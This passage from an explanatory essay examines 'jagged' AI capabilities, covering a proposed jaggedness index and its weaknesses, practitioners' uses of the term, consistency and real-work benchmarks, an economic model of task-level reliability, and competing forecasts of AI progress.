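$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here *x* is the model's score on task *i*, *μ* is the average human score and *σ* is the standard deviation of human scores, which measures how much people differ from one another. Second, they clip extreme values. With a limit of 3, anything above 3 becomes 3 and anything below −3 becomes −3:

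$$z'_i = \max(-3, \min(3, z_i))$$

Third, they take the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all *N* tasks, where $\bar{z}'$ is their mean:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z'_i - \bar{z}')^2}$$

*J* is 0 when the gap between a model and people has the same size and direction on every task. It reaches its maximum of 3 only when half the tasks are at one limit and half are at the other.

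Their example uses two benchmarks. The math benchmark is the 2025 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. People averaged 6.24 points on it, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so the model's z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. The visual reasoning benchmark is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few colored grids. People averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02. With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the z-scores.

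| Model | Math | Visual reasoning | Mean | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro was better at both tasks, but it improved more at the weaker one, so *J* fell by 0.60. Two tasks can only illustrate the method, and Morris and colleagues present them as an illustration. They leave measuring real models to later research.

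### How much the index depends on its inputs

The choice of tasks affects *J* even for the same model. If we added a second math contest on which Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 1.99, *J* would fall from 1.50 to 1.42. The difficulty of the tests also affects *J*. The AIME has 15 questions, so a perfect score gives a z-score of 2.50, while a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 gives only 1.57. A model that answered everything correctly on both would have a *J* of 0.47 and look somewhat jagged.

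The choice of comparison group matters just as much. The example compares the model's math to that of contest students, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, but its visual reasoning to that of people in general. Ordinary adults would do very badly on the AIME. If we used them as the baseline for math and assumed that both models hit the limit of 3, *J* would be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro would still look smoother, but both models would look more jagged than before.

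Another problem is that clipping can hide unevenness. If a model has raw z-scores of 3 on one task and 10 on another, both become 3, so *J* is 0 and the model looks perfectly smooth. Without clipping, *J* would be 3.5. Morris and colleagues limit the scores because one vastly superhuman skill would otherwise outweigh all the others, and a task that no human can do could produce an infinite score. They admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and mention a median-based alternative.

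But this weakness affects one of the main uses they propose for the index, which is to help governments and developers notice dangerous spikes of ability. They suggest that large changes in *J* could be an early warning. Once a skill has reached the limit, though, further growth in it no longer changes *J*, and *J* even falls if the model's other skills catch up. The raw score on each task is more informative than the index for this purpose.

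### People are jagged too

One objection is that people also have uneven abilities. A brilliant mathematician may be unable to draw or find their way home. Karpathy acknowledged this in December 2025.

Morris and colleagues reply that they compare models with a human population instead of an individual. A population is also better at some tasks than others, but they define its pattern of abilities as the baseline, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses counts as smooth. They accept that this makes jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept", because a model is jagged only in comparison with humans.

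The reply explains what the word means, but not how unusual a given *J* is. Individual people also differ from the population average, so each of them would have a *J* above zero. If two abilities were unrelated and normally distributed, about one person in five would have a *J* above Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, and about one in thirty above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50. Human abilities usually correlate, which would make gaps of that size rarer. Still, on these two tasks alone, Gemini 3 Pro might be no more uneven than many people. To show that a model is jagged in a way people are not, researchers would have to give individuals the same tests and calculate their *J*.

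### AGI as a floor

Morris and colleagues propose keeping the idea of AGI despite jaggedness. They would define AGI by the floor of a system's general abilities and track the spikes above it separately. They take their levels, which include "Emerging", "Competent" and "Expert", from an earlier taxonomy, *Levels of AGI*. A model with a low floor would have limited effects on society even if it were superb at mathematics, because most real work also needs some memory and planning. They argue that with a higher floor, the right spikes could transform parts of the economy before any system reached full AGI.

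The paper also hypothesizes that very jagged systems may mostly complement workers, because people keep an advantage wherever the model is weak. A smoother system might have little effect until it became cheaper than human labor, and then replace people quickly. The paper does not test this hypothesis.

A floor has the advantage of always revealing a zero, but it depends heavily on which abilities are listed. Adding an ability to the list can lower a system's floor but never raise it. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and physical movement, for example. If they included them, a chatbot's floor would be zero. Two researchers who agree on every test result could therefore still disagree about whether a system is AGI, because they use different lists.

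Morris and colleagues expect models to remain jagged, but they mention the opposite view, that jaggedness is temporary. A sufficiently advanced system, on this view, could direct its own learning and get rid of its relative weaknesses. It would need continual learning, which GPT-5 lacked entirely in Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

### How AI leaders use the idea

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has used a variant of the term, "artificial jagged intelligence" (AJI), which he did not claim to have coined. In a June 2025 interview, he said he used it because users see glimpses of something like AGI and, at the same time, failures which show that "we are far from AGI", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. AJI is thus a name for the present situation, without a test for when it would end. Pichai thought the label mattered less than the dramatic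 progress he expected by 2030.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind and now its chair, does not count an inconsistent system as AGI. The Hans India's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he used the phrase "jagged intelligence" on a Google podcast in 2025, when he contrasted a Gemini model's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad with its mistakes in high-school math. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying that such simple mistakes "shouldn't be possible for a true AGI system". NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums, Says Demis Hassabis* reports that he repeated the point at a summit in February 2026 and listed three missing abilities: consistency, continual learning and long-term planning.

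This sets a high minimum for every ability, but Hassabis also requires exceptional ability. He has proposed giving an AI only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and seeing whether it can work out what Einstein published in 1905. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes this test and covers Hassabis's October 2026 interview with The Wall Street Journal, in which he said he expected AGI within two or three years. Almost no well-educated adult would pass the test, so his standard is far stricter than that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

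OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been much more relaxed. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the briefing in which Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman's words are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own definition, which sets a standard that a system either meets or doesn't.

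### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 study that named the jagged frontier, has tried to capture both the strengths and the weaknesses of AI models in one term. In April 2025, he wrote that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could credibly count as "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He considered them superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but unreliable enough that it often took human expertise to tell where they worked. In a later essay, *The Shape of AI*, he was still puzzled that AI could be superhuman at medical diagnosis yet bad at fairly simple visual puzzles or running a vending machine.

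On 9 November 2026, Mollick applied the term "jagged AGI" to Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He defines AGI here as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer, and notes that this excludes the physical world, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs. He judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition. The remaining jaggedness is harder to describe because, he writes, it is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

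One of Mollick's tests bears directly on the economic definition. He told the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had handed in the plan at the end of a semester. But he stopped the experiment before the model could try to run the business, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money without giving them something of quality in return. The test therefore shows that the model can plan a business, but not whether it can run one.

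The gaps in taste showed up when Mollick asked the model to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He wanted something fun that would teach people about poetry. The first version was a fifteen-week course website with tests, accurate but joyless. When he asked for something beautiful, the model made a children's game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident readings of the poems without considering what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes but had not identified any of them on its own. Mollick found no major factual errors in the result, and he was unsure whether the problems came from the model's taste, a weakness in its abilities or his own vague instructions.

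These are one experienced user's impressions, and he chose the tasks himself. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026) found the demonstrations convincing but could not afford to repeat them. Downes also quotes Mollick wondering, "a bit anxiously", how long this phase of Jagged AGI will last. If Mollick is right about where the gaps now are, they will be hard to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues' total and the jaggedness index both need a score for every task, and there is no agreed way to score whether a website about poetry is joyless.

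## Uneven abilities, reliability and forecasts

Even if Mollick is right that the newest models seldom make simple errors, many uses require greater reliability. A model can be uneven between tasks, for example by writing sound code and dull prose. It can also be uneven within one task, answering correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, or failing after a small change of wording. This second kind of unevenness is most harmful in jobs with many steps, where errors add up as they did in the long logical formulas. If a job has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 74% of the time. To get all ten right 97% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.7% of the time. In practice, an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task with tools, may detect and correct a mistake, but a mistake it misses early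 on can spoil the later steps.

Random errors are also easier to guard against than consistent ones. If a model errs at random, a user can run it several times and take the most common answer. That does not help when a model makes the same mistake every time, as most did with the car-wash question.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, measures unevenness within a task. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

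The five best of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and related questions. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%. When one success in several attempts was enough, all five scored 100%, so they had the necessary abilities but did not use them every time.

Part of the drop is automatic, because any score below 100% falls when several answers have to be right together. Four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 89% of the time. The stricter score may therefore not be evidence of any additional weakness, but it is closer to what someone needs to know before letting a model work unsupervised.

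In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues gave each candidate question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. The exam's error rates are therefore probably higher than they would be on a random sample of easy questions.

However, the filter can admit questions that models almost always answer correctly. If all five models had a 99% chance of answering a question correctly, the chance of at least one error in 20 attempts would be 18%. Some questions probably got in because of a single chance error, and models would usually get those right the next time even if they had not improved. So the scores do not measure how often models fail at easy things in everyday use, or how much they have improved since the spring. They do show that some models are much more consistent than others on the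 same questions. The lowest consistency score in the paper's main chart is 18.6%.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. The 73% figure depends partly on how many of the questions involve images.

Models do better than people at some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), a benchmark about the positions of objects, GPT-6 Astra beat the pooled human participants in every category of questions about real images. People found it hard to judge whether objects were within a given number of centimeters of each other, getting 71.3% of these questions right, compared with 85.6% for GPT-6 Astra. People also tended to answer as if nothing had moved. They were right 84% of the time when a movement left the answer unchanged, but only 68.5% of the time when it changed the answer. On simulated images, however,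 people did better than all the base models. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

### Benchmark scores and real work

A model that does well on short questions can still fail to do a job well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) criticizes benchmarks on much the same grounds as Karpathy, and adds that many benchmarks compare new models with older ones instead of with people. In the first round of Epoch's tests, in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65% of the available points.

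The second round, in November, used newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. But on Epoch's own work, Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%.

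In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and struggle to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. Karpathy complained about a similar lack of self-knowledge in 2024. It makes the other weaknesses harder to fix, because a model that rates its own draft highest is less likely to revise it. But a single employer set the standard, which was demanding, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

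A combined index can hide differences even within technical work. Lee split Epoch's index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

The November models rank differently on another set of tasks. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, chosen because it expects the best models to be most valuable there. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite being weak at software engineering. The two results are compatible because the ranking of uneven models depends on the mix of tasks. An employer therefore learns more from a small test on its own work than from either list.

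OpenAI found similar differences inside its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

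Verifiability alone would not predict this order, because a machine can run inference code and measure the results. Other factors, such as how much an agent has to know about OpenAI's existing systems, may matter more. The figures also depend on which tasks researchers chose to give to agents. If they mostly chose tasks they expected agents to succeed at, agents would do worse on the rest.

### The value of knowing where a model works

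Epoch's staff could grade every result by hand, but checking everything removes much of the benefit of using a model. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats unevenness as an information problem, in which users have some idea of how good a model is on average but need to know how reliable it is on the specific task they give it.

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, starts with a bridge. The pylons are things the model knows, and the planks between them sag more over longer spans. Half of the spans are 2 meters long and half are 8 meters, so the average span is 5 meters. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, and the average span under their feet is

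$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ meters}$$

A person who can tolerate at most 6 meters would be right to stay off the bridge, even though the ordinary average is within that limit. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A benchmark that weights each span equally will make a model look better than it does to its users.

In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answers at random points with an average density of *λ*. Between two known points it has to interpolate, while the true answer wanders unpredictably. For a task at distance *d* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error is

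$$\sigma^2 = \frac{d(X-d)}{X}$$

This is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of the gap. The average gap has length 1/*λ*, but the average task falls in a gap twice as long, and the average squared error over all tasks comes to 1/(3*λ*). Relying on the AI for a task is worth

$$U = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{q}$$

to the user, where *q* is the largest error at which using it still pays. Not using the AI is worth 0. When mistakes are costly or hard to check, *q* is small.

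A "blind" user cannot see *σ*² for a given task and must either use the AI for everything or not use it at all. Using it is worthwhile only if *q* is at least 1/(3*λ*). A "calibrated" user can see *σ*² and relies on the AI only when the error is small enough, so access to the AI always has some value on average. Suppose the average squared error is twice what the user can tolerate. The blind user would lose 1 per task by relying on the AI, so should not use it. By Gans's formula, the calibrated user would gain about 0.18 per task by using the same AI on roughly a third of the tasks.

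Users still need this information as models improve, until the models are good enough to use blindly. Doubling the number of pylons in the example shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but the walker still walks 80% of the distance on the longer ones. In Gans's main model, the relative unevenness never falls as the AI improves, because Gans assumes that new knowledge lands at random. Labs do not train at random and can look for known failures and fill those gaps first, so the result does not establish that real models will remain jagged.

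Gans's perfectly calibrated user is also an idealization. Real users have to learn from experience where a model works, and Gans shows that this can be slow when tasks vary in many ways at once. The consultants in the 2023 experiment had not learned it well enough to reject GPT-4's bad answers. Inconsistency makes it harder to learn, because one correct answer is weak evidence that the model will get nearly the same question right next time.

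### Will the gaps slow AI progress?

Forecasters disagree about how much the remaining weaknesses matter. In October 2025 Karpathy put AGI about a decade away. He then described a jump in coding agents' abilities that December. His theory predicts fast progress in coding, and he expected other problems, such as continual learning, to need new ideas, so the jump does not by itself refute his forecast. The jump matters much more to the forecast if better coding agents can help find those ideas.

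That possibility is central to the forecast of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. On this view, a model that is good enough at AI research can help remove its own weaknesses elsewhere, so it doesn't have to be good at everything first.

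Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes such an estimate for Anthropic, a possibly twofold speed-up. It comes from a heavily redacted study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

However, AI is weak at some parts of AI research, which can limit the speed-up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes half of the work ten times faster but does not help with the other half. The project then takes 55 days, which is less than twice as fast. Even if the first half took no time, the project would still take 50 days. OpenAI's figures suggest that AI still gives little or no help with some parts of research. The AI Futures Project's forecast therefore requires progress on those parts as well.

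In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also published on 10 November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

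Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had made a related argument in an October 2025 talk. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things and may be very disruptive soon. She objects to extending a smooth curve to its end and ignoring what happens on the way. She gives four reasons why unevenness might last:

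- Some results, such as those of a business strategy, are hard to verify.
- Some jobs depend on context that nobody can easily paste into a model. One of Toner's colleagues manages grants through several awkward university portals, and has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to call for an exception.
- Some settings contain adversaries who try to make the model fail. A research team using AI faces few of them, but a military or a public website faces many.
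- Some work is physical, or depends on physical experience. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment and works out why they don't fit.

Toner's list also helps explain why AI research might move faster than other fields. Much of the work is code, the people involved want the model to succeed, and little of it requires a workshop. So she could be right about most of the economy even if the AI Futures Project is right about the labs. She describes the belief that automated AI research will fix everything else as a typical case of expecting jaggedness to disappear, but does not say it is obviously wrong.

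She infers that people who want AI to help with safety research or defenses against pandemics may be making a mistake if they wait for better models. If progress is uneven, those uses may lag unless somebody works on them now.

### What METR measured

METR tries to measure progress across many kinds of tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

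A 50% success rate is a low standard for unsupervised work. If a model failed at a constant rate per hour of task length, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would shrink to about 9 hours at 80% and a little over one hour at 97%. METR's tasks may not follow that rule exactly, but the calculation shows why a model with a long horizon at 50% success can still need close supervision.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether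 METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time too.

A bigger question is whether the trend carries over to ordinary research work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam found that, at 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the gap was growing. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a time horizon as the length of job a model can take over. It matters less for forecasts of growth, because models' performance on a company's internal work can improve quickly from a lower starting point. For example, OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October.

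METR's open-ended tasks bear most directly on the dispute. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, which is evidence against the idea that models improve only on tasks that can be checked automatically. The best models still did poorly on some tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same article, Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

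These findings fit parts of both forecasts. The AI Futures Project's forecast requires models to improve at the parts of research where they are weak, and METR found some improvement. The remaining gap between open-ended and checkable abilities is consistent with the view of Kapoor and co-authors, but the gap is growing only if open-ended abilities improve more slowly, which is difficult to measure without a common scale. METR's tests cannot assess their larger claim, that institutions set the pace of change, because a model can pass every test before a hospital or a ministry has changed how it works.
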